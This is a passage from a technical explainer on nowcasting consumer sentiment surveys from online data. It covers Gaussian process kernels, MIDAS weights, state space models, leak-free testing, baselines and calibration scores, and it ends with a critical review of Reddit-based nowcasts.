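The fit to the training data improved greatly, but the typical error on new data fell by less than 3%. The predictive variance fell by a fifth, so the model became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. The log loss, which penalises errors more heavily when the predictive variance is small, got worse. The complexity term in the marginal likelihood gives much less protection against overfitting when the modeller tunes 19 hyperparameters to 100 values.

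Hauzenberger and colleagues use a common length scale because they consider separate ones computationally demanding and unreliable. They give it a prior that favours long length scales, and average over its plausible values instead of picking the best one. With a few dozen survey readings, a common length scale on a few well-chosen features is the safer starting point.

### Adding and multiplying kernels

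A modeller can also combine simple kernels, each covering part of the input. The smallest useful case has one kernel for time and one for online features:

k = k_time(t, t′) + k_online(x, x′)

Adding two kernels models the survey indicator as the sum of two independent functions, one for slow movements that the online data miss and one for movements that track the online data. Multiplying the kernels instead makes two dates similar only if they are close in time and have similar online data.

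The table uses a length scale of 2.1 months for time and 1 for the sentiment score. In the sum, each kernel has half the signal variance. "Alike" means the scores differ by 0.1, and "unlike" means they differ by 2.4.

| Past survey | Correlation, sum | Correlation, product |
|---|---|---|
| One month ago, online data alike | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| One month ago, online data unlike | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Five years ago, online data alike | 0.49 | 0.00 |
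| Five years ago, online data unlike | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the earlier example, the five-year-old reading of 72 has online data like this week's, and last month's reading of 96 does not. The sum of the time and online kernels uses both readings and gives a nowcast of 84.2, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The product of the kernels uses almost nothing from either reading and gives 90.4, with a standard deviation of 10.0. The online kernel alone gave 73.0, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The sum's wider band is more believable than that because the two sources of information conflict. If the score fell to −5, the online part of the sum would drop out, but last month's survey would still affect the nowcast through the time kernel.

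The product kernel is useful if the meaning of the online data changes over the years, because it limits comparisons to recent dates. But it needs many recent readings, and a monthly survey provides few.

A sum also lets the modeller split the nowcast into parts. In the example, the online data lower it by 8.4 points from the prior mean of 90, and recent history raises it by 2.5. Pokhriyal and colleagues use this property to show which topics on Reddit account for an estimate. The posterior variances of the parts add up only approximately to the variance of the nowcast, although Pokhriyal and colleagues write that they add up in the same way as the estimates. The surveys measure the sum of the parts, so if one part is higher than estimated, another is probably lower. In the example, the two variances add up to 61.2, while the variance of the nowcast is 59.3.

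Their own model has two kernels for each topic, one for content (the embeddings) and one for sentiment. It multiplies the two within a topic and adds the results across topics. With two topics, the model has seven hyperparameters: four length scales, two signal variances and the noise variance. It has no kernel over time, but they name adding one as a possible extension. Hauzenberger and colleagues instead include earlier values of the target series in the feature vector.

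### Matching weekly signals to monthly surveys

A monthly survey has one reading for about every four weekly values of an online signal. The simplest solution is to average the weekly values, which also reduces noise. But an average gives the first week of the month the same weight as the last, so it responds slowly when opinion changes.

Giving every week its own coefficient avoids this, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, give the example of six months of daily financial data, which would need 132. Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, makes the weights follow a curve with only a few parameters. The exponential Almon version with two parameters gives the value k periods back a weight of

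w_k = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all K periods, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the four weekly values of a signal, from the latest to the oldest, are −1.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.1, the numerators are 0.905, 0.670, 0.407 and 0.202, which add up to 2.184. Dividing by that total gives the weights, and the monthly value is

0.414 × (−1.2) + 0.307 × 0.2 + 0.186 × 0.6 + 0.092 × 0.8 ≈ −0.25

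The table compares this with two other settings. The last column gives the noise in the monthly value relative to the noise in a single week, assuming weekly errors are independent.

| θ₁, θ₂ | Weights, latest to oldest week | Monthly value | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0, −0.1 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.19, 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1, −0.25 | 0.27, 0.34, 0.27, 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

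Favouring recent weeks changes the sign of the signal and adds little noise. Whether it improves the nowcast depends on when the survey takes place. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, Statistics Netherlands conducted its consumer confidence interviews in the first ten working days of the month. Posts from the last two weeks could not have influenced those answers, so weights that favour the earlier weeks would probably match that month's reading best. A user who wants to know the public mood at the end of the month would instead favour the recent weeks.

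In a Gaussian process, the modeller applies the weights first and then compares the resulting monthly values with the kernel. With the declining weights above, a change in the latest week moves the monthly value 4.5 times as far as the same change in the oldest week. Hauzenberger and colleagues show that this weighting is equivalent to building a particular pattern of length scales into the kernel. It partly replaces automatic relevance determination and uses far fewer parameters. Ten features over four weeks would need 40 length scales, whereas one weighting curve for all ten needs two parameters. However, two months with very different weekly paths are identical inputs to the kernel if their weighted values are the same.

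The discussion paper *U-MIDAS* notes that a weighting curve may be unnecessary when the two frequencies are close, as with monthly predictors of a quarterly series. Even in that case, Hauzenberger and colleagues found that models with a separate input for every month were rarely among the best. The case for a curve should be stronger with daily posts and a monthly survey. *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts* (Lehrer, Xie and Zeng, 2021) measured Twitter sentiment every hour and developed a version of MIDAS that discounts older data less steeply. This version forecast consumer confidence substantially better than the common alternatives.

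MIDAS weights also make it harder to test whether the signal affects the indicator. If the signal has no effect, every set of weights fits equally well, so the data contain no information about θ₁ and θ₂. Ghysels and colleagues warn that standard test statistics then do not follow their usual distributions.

### Survey and signal as two views of one hidden series

All of these models take the online signal as an input and treat its value as exact. The alternative is to treat the survey and the signal as noisy measurements related to the same hidden series. Each then has its own error, and the model can still make an estimate when one is missing.

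In the example with surveys at months 0 and 2, the surveys alone gave an estimate of 87.6 for month 3, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Suppose an online signal, converted to index points, gives 80 for month 3, with an independent error of 6 points. Weighting the two by the inverse of their variances gives 83.7, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the signal's error were 12 points, the signal would get less weight, and the result would be 86.0, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

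Van den Brakel and colleagues built such a model for Dutch consumer confidence. It gives the survey index and the social media index separate trends whose changes can be correlated. Between June 2010 and March 2015 the survey index was always negative and the social media index always positive, but this difference in level doesn't matter because the model uses only the correlation between their changes. If that correlation is close to 1, a single trend drives both series. *Daily news sentiment and monthly surveys*, a working paper on Belgian consumer confidence, similarly places one hidden series behind monthly surveys and daily news.

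Models of this type usually take a state space form, with equations for how the hidden quantities change each month. The Kalman filter then updates the estimates as data arrive. If all the errors are normally distributed, the hidden series and the measurements are jointly Gaussian, so the approach is closely related to Gaussian process regression on time. In practice, the difference is that these models assume a linear link between signal and indicator, whereas a kernel on features can fit a curved one.

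Statistics Netherlands has used a state space model for its monthly unemployment figures since 2010. Every month its labour force survey has five separate samples, which interviewers are contacting for the first, second, third, fourth or fifth time, at three-month intervals. The first interviews systematically give higher unemployment than the later ones. For each sample, the model assumes

survey estimate = unemployment + bias of that sample + survey error

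It sets the bias of the first interviews to zero and lets the other four drift. Unemployment is the sum of a seasonal pattern and a level, which moves as follows:

level this month = level last month + slope last month

slope this month = slope last month + shock

Schiavoni and colleagues extended this model with Google searches and with claimant counts, the number of people registered for unemployment benefits. They used principal components to compress the search terms into one or two factors. Like the slope, each factor changes by a shock each month, and the model estimates the correlation between the two shocks. They linked searches to the slope because people tend to start looking for work online when they lose a job, so searches should reflect the change in unemployment more than its level.

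They decided against using the searches as ordinary regression inputs because the searches would then have explained most of the trend, leaving only the remainder in the model's trend component. That is a serious drawback for an agency that publishes the trend, but it matters less to someone who only wants a nowcast of the total.

The data ran from January 2004 to May 2019, and the researchers made nowcasts for the last three years, re-estimating the model each time. The table shows the average variance of the nowcasts made with monthly search data and one factor, relative to that of the model with survey data alone.

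| Added to the survey | Variance, unemployment | Variance, slope |
|---|---|---|
| 162 search terms | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 39 selected search terms | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Claimant counts | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Claimant counts and selected terms | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The largest variance reduction for unemployment, 22%, makes the band about 12% narrower. Selected searches alone make it about 6% narrower. Claimant counts helped more than searches with unemployment itself, even though they arrive a month late, but searches helped more with the slope.

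The correlation between the search factor and the slope depended heavily on which search terms were included. With all 162 terms, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then used the elastic net, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, to keep the terms that best matched the estimated changes in unemployment. The correlation rose to 0.90 in absolute value and became highly significant. But the significance test did not account for the terms having been chosen to match the same series, so it probably overstates the evidence.

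A more basic limitation is that all the figures in the table are variances calculated by the model, not errors against outcomes, because true unemployment is unobserved. If the model overestimates the correlation, the variance it calculates will fall even if the nowcasts do not improve.

Schiavoni and colleagues measured actual errors in a simulation, where they knew the hidden series. With a correlation of 0.6 between the shocks, using 100 auxiliary series lowered the mean squared error of the level by only 3% and that of the slope by 19%. With a correlation of 0.99, the reductions were 28% and 80%. With no correlation, the errors rose by 3% to 4%, so irrelevant data did little harm.

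The level probably gained so much less because of the timing in the model's equations. This month's level depends on last month's slope, so this month's searches mostly help estimate the change to come. This may also partly explain why the nowcasts did not become steadily more precise over the month when the researchers switched to weekly searches. They attribute the weaker weekly results to noisier data and to the survey's design, which forced them to keep the model itself monthly.

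## How should a nowcast and its band be tested?

A fair test uses the model as it could have been used at the time. For each past date, the model uses only the survey readings and online data that existed then to estimate a reading that is not among them.

### Refit, predict, move on

Suppose the training window is 48 months. The tester fits the model to the readings for January 2012 to December 2015, makes a nowcast with a band for January 2016, and compares both with that month's reading. The window then moves forward a month, the tester refits the model, hyperparameters included, and the next nowcast is for February. Two years of this give 24 errors, and

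RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₄²) / 24]

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a nowcast repeatedly, moving the end of the training data forward at each step. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes a fixed-length window, which drops the oldest reading at each step, from an expanding one. A fixed-length window is suitable when the link between posts and sentiment changes over the years, and an expanding window when the series is short. Splitting the data only once is simpler, but it gives a single error for each prediction step and mixes one-month nowcasts with 24-month forecasts.

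Another common method, random cross-validation, hides randomly chosen readings and estimates them from the rest. For a Gaussian process in time, this mostly tests how well the model fills gaps between readings, which is easier than nowcasting. In the earlier worked example, the predictive standard deviation was 4.6 points for a month between two surveys and 6.4 for the month after the last one. Random cross-validation would therefore understate the typical error of a nowcast.

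Testing on the readings used for fitting is worse still. Pion and Vazquez (2025) point out in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* that if the measurements have no noise, the band covers all the training data whatever the model. With noisy measurements, coverage is still close to 100%. In the worked example, the estimate on a survey date typically differs from that date's reading by 0.45 points, while the band for a new reading extends 5.5 points either side.

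The choice of test period also matters, because a test confined to calm years can miss how a model's performance changes in a recession. In a later version of *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, Ferrara and Simoni (2020) tested nowcasts of economic growth in a stable period, a downturn and the recession of 2008–09. Selecting the most relevant Google series beforehand improved the nowcasts in the first two periods, but in the recession a model with all the Google series and no official data tended to do best.

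### Leaks

A leak is any way that information from after the nowcast date gets into the nowcast. Leaks are easy to create by accident because the tester has the whole data set, including the later data.

Smoothing is a common cause of leakage. A centred three-month average for May includes June's reading, so a model that uses it to nowcast June already has part of the answer. Suppose sentiment is a random walk, so its monthly changes are unpredictable. Successive changes in its three-month average share two of their three monthly shocks, which gives them a correlation of 2/3. A model that extrapolates from the last change in the average would still have an RMSE 25% lower than one that carries the last average forward. With a centred average, nobody could achieve that gain in practice, because the latest average would not exist yet. A trailing average, which covers the current month and the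 two before it, removes the leak. The 25% gain would then be real but of little value, because two of the three readings in June's average were already known in May.

Choosing features on the full sample is harder to spot. Ferrara and Simoni's *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?* (2019 version) started with 1,776 series of Google searches from six countries. If all of them were independent noise, the best would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.6 with GDP growth over 34 quarters. A tester who picked that series using the whole sample would find a similar correlation in the test period, because the test period helped to pick it, but the expected correlation on new data would be zero. Ferrara and Simoni avoided this problem by choosing the series and the model's settings using only the training data, separately for each of the 13 weeks in each of nine test quarters.

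Hewamalage and colleagues warn that rescaling a series before splitting it into training and test periods lets information from the test period into the model. If a tester standardises sentiment using its average up to 2010, a Gaussian process tested on 2008 starts with a prior mean that already reflects the financial crisis.

Revised data can also leak information that was not available when the nowcast would have been made. Statistical agencies correct their figures for months or years, and a database normally holds only the latest version. A pseudo-real-time test follows the release dates but uses revised figures. A true real-time test uses the figures as they stood on the day, which requires an archive of old versions. Ferrara and Simoni ran both tests, and the errors were somewhat larger in true real time. Ferrara and Simoni also left a gap of two quarters between the training data and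 the nowcast, because GDP figures can arrive late. The figure for the first quarter of 2014 came out on 4 June, so a nowcast for the second quarter made before then could not have used it.

Timing can go wrong even with data that nobody revises. A model that averages a whole month of posts cannot produce a nowcast until the month is over. For the Michigan index, such a nowcast would arrive two weeks after the preliminary reading it was meant to anticipate.

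A newer kind of leak comes from pretrained models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the inputs from leaks through a model's weights, which cleaning the data set cannot remove. For example, the training data of a language model trained on text from 2020 includes descriptions of the pandemic. The risk is probably small if the model only sorts posts by meaning, and much greater if a researcher asks it for the level of consumer sentiment in April 2020.

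The surest way to prevent leakage is to publish each nowcast before the survey reading exists. *fev-bench* (2025) lists this among the few designs that eliminate leakage, but notes that it means waiting months for the outcomes. With a monthly survey, collecting 24 outcomes takes two years.

### Baselines

An RMSE of 6.5 points is hard to interpret without comparing it to the error of a simpler method. The simplest baseline carries the last reading forward. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if the series is a random walk, this is the best possible forecast and any apparent improvement on it is luck. An autoregression on one or two previous readings is a slightly more demanding baseline. The most informative baseline is a Gaussian process in time alone, because it can be identical to the full model except for the online data.

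The table shows each baseline's expected RMSE one month after the last survey if sentiment follows the Matérn 3/2 process from the earlier worked example.

| Baseline | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|
| Long-run mean | 10.2 |
| Last reading carried forward | 6.9 |
| Autoregression on one reading | 6.5 |
| Autoregression on two readings | 6.3 |
| Gaussian process in time | 6.3 |

The Gaussian process in time has an RMSE below 6.5 without any online data. So if a model with online data had an RMSE of 6.5, its 6% improvement over the last reading would not be evidence that the online data helped.

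The baseline should also include whatever other data a user would have. Ferrara and Simoni found Google searches useful in the first four weeks of a quarter, before any official data about it were available. In the fifth week, when the first business and consumer survey arrived, adding Google data to the official data raised the RMSE from 0.18 to 0.24.

These comparisons are uncertain. If errors are independent and normal, an RMSE from n readings has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value. That is 14% for 24 readings and 24% for the nine quarters in Ferrara and Simoni's test. Comparing two models on the same months is more precise, because a surprising month usually increases both models' errors, but a difference of a few per cent over two years is still weak evidence that one model is better.

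Correlation is a poor substitute for comparison with a baseline. In the example, last month's reading has a correlation of 0.77 with this month's, although it contains no news about this month. Averaging both over three months raises the correlation to 0.90. Trends can also produce high correlations between unrelated series. The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however long the series are. Correlating the monthly changes is a better check, because a shared trend then contributes little.

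Charts can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a line made by carrying the last value forward looks like an excellent forecast because it has the same shape as the actual series, one step late. Readers judge the forecast by the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap.

### Coverage is not enough

The basic test of a band is coverage, the share of readings that fall inside it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should make the distributions as sharp, or narrow, as possible, subject to calibration.

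They showed why both matter by simulating 10,000 outcomes. For each one, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and gave the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knew μ but mixed the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. A fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chose at random among a forecast that was too high, one too low and one too wide.

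| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% band | Average width | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage alone cannot distinguish the four forecasters. The climatological forecaster corresponds to a nowcasting model that ignores the online data and recent surveys and always returns its prior. Its band is calibrated but has no value as a nowcast.

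Even coverage and average width together can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a process whose uncertainty changed over time and compared the correct 95% band with one designed to have the smallest average width. Both had 95% coverage, and the average widths were 4.00 and 3.79. But the narrower band achieved this by shrinking to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, which is when a user most needs a band. They propose the interval score, which for a 95% band is equivalent to

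interval score = width + 40 × distance by which the reading falls outside

Lower is better. On this scale, the correct band scored 4.8 and the narrower one 5.2.

### The probability integral transform

Checking the coverage of a 95% band tests only one level, and a model could get that level right and others wrong. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests all levels together. It is the probability that the model gave to a reading at or below the one that occurred. Suppose a nowcast is 84, with a predictive standard deviation of 4, and the reading is 90. The reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the nowcast, so its PIT value is 0.93.

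If the model is calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe the usual faults. A U shape means the stated distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, the lowest and highest tenths of the scale together contain 52% of the values instead of 20%.

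With 24 readings, a ten-bar histogram would average 2.4 values per bar, so its shape would be mostly due to chance. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the straight line expected from a calibrated model. All four forecasters in their simulation had nearly flat histograms, so the PIT has the same main weakness as coverage.

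### Log loss and the continuous ranked probability score

Scoring rules combine accuracy, calibration and sharpness in one number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe. Log loss, which is proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the reading. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

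log loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/2σ²

The first part penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises an error that is large relative to σ. Suppose two models both miss a reading by 6 points, one with a predicted standard deviation of 6 and the other with an overconfident 2.

honest: 2.71 + 36/72 = 3.21

overconfident: 1.61 + 36/8 = 6.11

The RMSE is the same for both, but the honest model gave the actual reading 18 times as much probability density.

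The scores need to be averaged over many months, because a single month can favor the overconfident model. If the error had been 1 point, that model would have scored 1.74 and the well-calibrated one 2.72 (lower is better). When true errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the overconfident model gets the better score whenever the error is smaller than 3.1 points, which happens in about 40% of months.

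The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is less sensitive to extreme errors. It measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the reading, added up over all possible values. For a normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The CRPS is in the indicator's own units and equals the absolute error for a forecast with no band, so it can be used to compare a nowcast that has a band with a single-number baseline.

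The next table gives average scores for models that make the same errors, with a true standard deviation of 6 points, but report different standard deviations.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% band | Average log loss | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 6.11 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.02 | 3.66 |
| 6 | 95% | 3.21 | 3.39 |
| 12 | 99.99% | 3.53 | 3.93 |

Both scores are best when the stated standard deviation is correct. Log loss penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution, while the CRPS is about equally bad for stated standard deviations of 2 and 12. This heavy penalty makes log loss sensitive to outliers. A reading five stated standard deviations from the nowcast adds 12.5 to the log loss, which could decide a comparison based on 24 months.

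Log loss is closely related to the marginal likelihood used for fitting. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Philip Dawid that splits the marginal likelihood into one-step-ahead predictions. In the worked example, the first reading of 96 has a log loss of 3.41, and the second reading of 88, predicted from the first, has a log loss of 3.26. Their sum, 6.7, is the negative of the log marginal likelihood found earlier. The moving-window test differs because the hyperparameters must be set before each reading arrives.

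### Too few surveys to judge a band

Two years of monthly testing give 24 readings. A calibrated 95% band should miss 1.2 of them on average, and if the misses are independent, the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(24, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁴⁻ᵏ

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k months from 24. This gives 0.292 for no misses, 0.369 for one, 0.223 for two and 0.086 for three, a total of 0.970. A tester who rejects the band at four or more misses will therefore reject a calibrated one 3% of the time.

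If the stated standard deviation is 28% too small, the true coverage is 84%. With a miss probability of 0.16, the same calculation gives a 45% chance that the band has three misses or fewer and passes the test, even though it is much too narrow.

To keep the rate of each kind of mistake below 5%, the tester needs 79 monthly readings, which take more than six and a half years to collect, and a rule that rejects the band at eight or more misses.

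| True coverage | Chance of passing, 24 readings | Chance of passing, 79 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 96% |
| 90% | 79% | 46% |
| 84% | 45% | 5% |
| 75% | 12% | under 0.1% |

Distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% with the same reliability would take about 300 monthly readings, or 25 years. If 22 of 24 readings fall inside the band, the observed coverage is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 73% to 99%. A calibrated 95% band has no misses in 24 months 29% of the time, so perfect coverage over that period is not evidence that the band is too wide.

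Counting misses ignores how far outside the band a reading falls. The tester can instead divide each error by its stated standard deviation, square the results and average them. The average should be about 1. With 24 readings and the same 3% rate of false alarms, the 84% band passes this test 29% of the time instead of 45%, and 50 readings are enough to bring both kinds of mistake below 5%. However, the test assumes normal errors, so one outlier can cause a rejection.

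All these figures assume that misses are independent. If they always came in pairs of consecutive months, the rule of four misses would reject a calibrated band 12% of the time instead of 3%. Misses are especially likely to cluster when prediction steps are long, because an unexpected fall in sentiment affects every nowcast made before the next survey. They also cluster when weekly nowcasts are scored against overlapping monthly averages, so 100 such nowcasts may contain little more information than 24 separate surveys.

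### Survey error belongs in the band

As the worked example showed, a correct band for the indicator looks too narrow when checked against survey readings, because those readings include survey error. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, give an example in which the true quantity has a variance of 2, its forecast is perfect, and the measurements have a variance of 3. The forecast's 95% bands would then contain only 89% of the measurements.

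The same problem affects scoring rules. Ferro's *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (2017) shows that when measurements contain error, proper scores favour good forecasts of the measurements over good forecasts of the truth. A modeller who widened the indicator band until it scored well would end up with the band for a new reading. It is simpler to test the band for a new reading from the start, using the predictive variance.

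Ferro also proposed a correction for testers who want to score the indicator band itself. As Bessac and Naveau present it, the correction to log loss subtracts the measurement's error variance, ω², from the squared error:

corrected log loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/2σ²

On average, the corrected score equals the score that the forecast would have received against the truth. RMSE can be corrected in the same way, by subtracting the survey's error variance from the squared RMSE, if the survey error is independent of the nowcast's error. With a sampling variance of 2.9 for the Michigan telephone survey, an RMSE of 5.0 against the survey readings implies an RMSE of about 4.7 against the indicator itself. The correction requires a known error variance, and the published margin of error covers only part of it.

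A nowcast's score also depends on how noisy the survey is. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that even a proper score may rank forecasts wrongly if they are tested against outcomes with different amounts of noise. Suppose a nowcast is typically 4 points from the indicator's true value. Its RMSE would be 4.3 against monthly Michigan telephone readings, 5.3 against seven-day averages and 10.1 against single days. A researcher who compared these figures might conclude that the nowcast works better for months than for days, although its accuracy is the same.

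Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, note that ignoring changes in noise can make predictive intervals too narrow or too wide. If the number of interviews varies, a model that assumes constant noise could have the right coverage overall but too low for small surveys and too high for large ones, so the tester should check small and large surveys separately.

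A band may pass every test against the readings and still be wrong for the indicator. In the worked example, the predictive variance for month 1 was 21.4, of which 17.4 was uncertainty about the indicator and 4 was survey error. A model that swapped the two figures would give the same band for the reading and the same coverage, PIT value and log loss, but its band for the indicator would be plus or minus 3.9 points instead of 8.2.

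## How well did Reddit posts predict US consumer sentiment?

Nowcasts based on Reddit posts tracked the long recovery in US consumer sentiment after the financial crisis, but their errors were larger than those from repeating the last survey reading, and their uncertainty bands were too narrow. These results come from two studies by Pokhriyal and colleagues at Dartmouth College, published in 2020 and 2021. The first used a standard Gaussian process, and the second used a sum of several. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their text-processing tools predate today's language models. No other team appears to have published a rerun of either model.

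### Posts, features and training windows

The posts came from three subreddits, which are Reddit's forums on particular topics, and ran from March 2008 to August 2019.

| Subreddit | Posts | Comments | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 114,040 | 361,725 | 16,313 |
| Finance | 198,176 | 255,006 | 53,680 |
| Jobs | 267,767 | 1,384,548 | 125,422 |

The 2020 study started with 169 features. A hundred described the content of the posts using doc2vec, an older method of turning a text into an embedding. Another 64 counted words in different categories, four gave the sentiment of the posts, and one gave the average sentiment of the comments. Pokhriyal and colleagues compressed the content and word-category features into the principal components that accounted for 90% of the variance. They also tried giving more weight to posts from trustworthy users, whom they identified with a classifier that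 was right 67% of the time. The weighting did not improve the nowcasts, so they dropped it.

The model used the Matérn 3/2 kernel with a single length scale. Its only inputs were the Reddit features, which did not directly include the age of each survey reading. The training window was 48 months for monthly data and 730 days for daily data. Since the data start in March 2008, the first monthly nowcast would be for March 2012, leaving 90 months for testing. The daily tests run from about March 2010 to May 2017, when the daily version of the Michigan index ends.

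For the daily tests, the researchers averaged both the index and the Reddit features over 7, 14 or 28 days. Two 28-day averages that end a day apart share 27 days of interviews, and the model predicted the next day's average almost perfectly. The researchers recognised that this accuracy came from the overlap, so they judged the model only at prediction steps of 28 days or more, where the averages share no interviews. In each test, the model had the Reddit posts for the date it was estimating, but its survey data stopped one prediction step earlier.

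Matching each survey with earlier or later posts gave worse results than matching it with posts from the same period as its interviews, so Reddit neither led the survey nor lagged behind it. The posts could therefore be used for nowcasts, but this result gives no reason to expect them to predict sentiment in advance.

### Content worked better than sentiment

On monthly data, the RMSE was 5.70 points one month after the last survey reading. On daily data with 28-day averages, it was 5.52 points at 28 days. The two figures are close, although the test periods and training windows differ.

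The errors were larger with less averaging, at 6.32 points for 14-day averages and 7.30 points for 7-day averages. A 7-day average uses about a quarter as many survey interviews as a 28-day average. Based on the earlier estimate of sampling error, the smaller sample accounts for about 40% of the difference in squared error between the two.

The daily data also showed which features mattered.

| Features | RMSE | Correlation with the index |
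|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 9.26 | 0.69 |
| Content only | 5.58 | 0.88 |
| All Reddit features | 5.52 | 0.89 |

Adding sentiment to content reduced the error by only 1%, so what people wrote about was much more useful than whether they sounded positive or negative. Pokhriyal and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason earlier social media studies, most of which relied on sentiment, did not hold up on newer data.

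The nowcasts followed the general course of the index and some of its smaller movements between 2012 and 2015. They were less accurate at turning points. The model underestimated the peaks of January 2015 and January 2017. When the index fell steeply from 71.5 in June 2011 to 55.8 in August, the nowcasts showed only part of the fall, and showed it late. Users would most want a nowcast for this kind of change.

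### The last reading carried forward

The 2020 study compared the Reddit model with a Gaussian process that had only time as its input. The time-only model had an RMSE of 12.43 points, more than twice the Reddit model's, and Pokhriyal and colleagues took this as evidence that Reddit data improved the estimates. In the 2021 study, the time-only RMSE was 7.31. Neither paper explains why the two time-only figures differ, and neither appears to report the error from using the last survey reading as the estimate.

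That error is easy to calculate from public data. The University of Michigan's *Components of the Index of Consumer Sentiment* lists monthly values for two sub-indices, one for current conditions and one for expectations. The formula for the main index implies that

index = 0.391 × current conditions + 0.609 × expectations

This gives 98.4 for July 2019 and 89.8 for August 2019. The 8.6-point fall matches the one in the University of Michigan's *Surveys of Consumers* (2019). The next table compares the Reddit model's published errors on monthly data with the errors from carrying the last available reading forward, calculated for test months up to August 2019.

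| Months since the last reading used | RMSE, Reddit model | RMSE, last reading carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.70 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6.20 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.47 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6.90 | 5.2 |

Using the last survey reading as the prediction was more accurate than the Reddit model at every horizon. Even a five-month-old reading had a smaller typical error than a Reddit nowcast that used last month's survey and this month's posts. With 90 test months, the standard error of the Reddit model's RMSE is roughly 0.4 points, so the one-month difference is far too large to be due to chance.

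The nowcasts also had a lower correlation with the monthly index than the previous reading did over the same months (0.85 versus about 0.92).

On the daily data, the Reddit model's error was closer to that of carrying the last survey reading forward at long prediction steps. For monthly readings from March 2010 to May 2017, carrying the last reading forward gives an RMSE of 3.7 points at one month, compared with 5.52 for the Reddit model at 28 days. At two months the errors are 5.2 and 6.31, and at 168 days, or about five and a half months, they are about 7.1 and 7.79. The Reddit model's error started high but grew slowly with time since the last survey.

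An even cruder baseline, the average of the previous two years of readings, has an RMSE of about 6.6 points over the period of the daily tests. Both time-only models did worse, so they were poor tests of how much past readings can predict. The nowcasts based on sentiment alone also did worse, with an RMSE of 9.26. The full Reddit model did better than the two-year average, but only by about one point.

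Predicting that next month's reading will equal the last one is hard to improve on, partly because much of the error is unavoidable. Each reading has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, and the independent errors in the two readings account for about half of the squared difference between them.

The posts may still have contained useful information. The Reddit model had no kernel over time, so it could not give the latest reading extra weight for being recent. A fairer test would be to add Reddit features to a nowcast that already uses the last reading. Suppose the Reddit model and the last reading have RMSEs of 5.5 and 3.7 points, respectively, and independent errors. The best weighted average would give Reddit 31% of the weight and reduce the RMSE to 3.1. But the errors are probably correlated, since both include the sampling error of the same new survey and both predictions are likely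 to miss the same sudden moves. If the correlation is 0.67 (3.7/5.5), Reddit adds nothing to the weighted average. The published results do not include this correlation.

Another possible explanation for the success of content is that the topics people discuss change gradually, so posts from one month tend to resemble posts from neighbouring months. A kernel on content would then give high weight to recent surveys even if the posts revealed nothing about the public mood. The nowcast would be a kind of average of recent readings, and its RMSE should fall between the 3.7 of the last reading and the 6.6 of the two-year average, as the actual figure of 5.5 does. Adding a kernel over time would help to separate the two explanations, because content would then stop reducing the error if it only indicated when the posts were written.

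### The group-additive model

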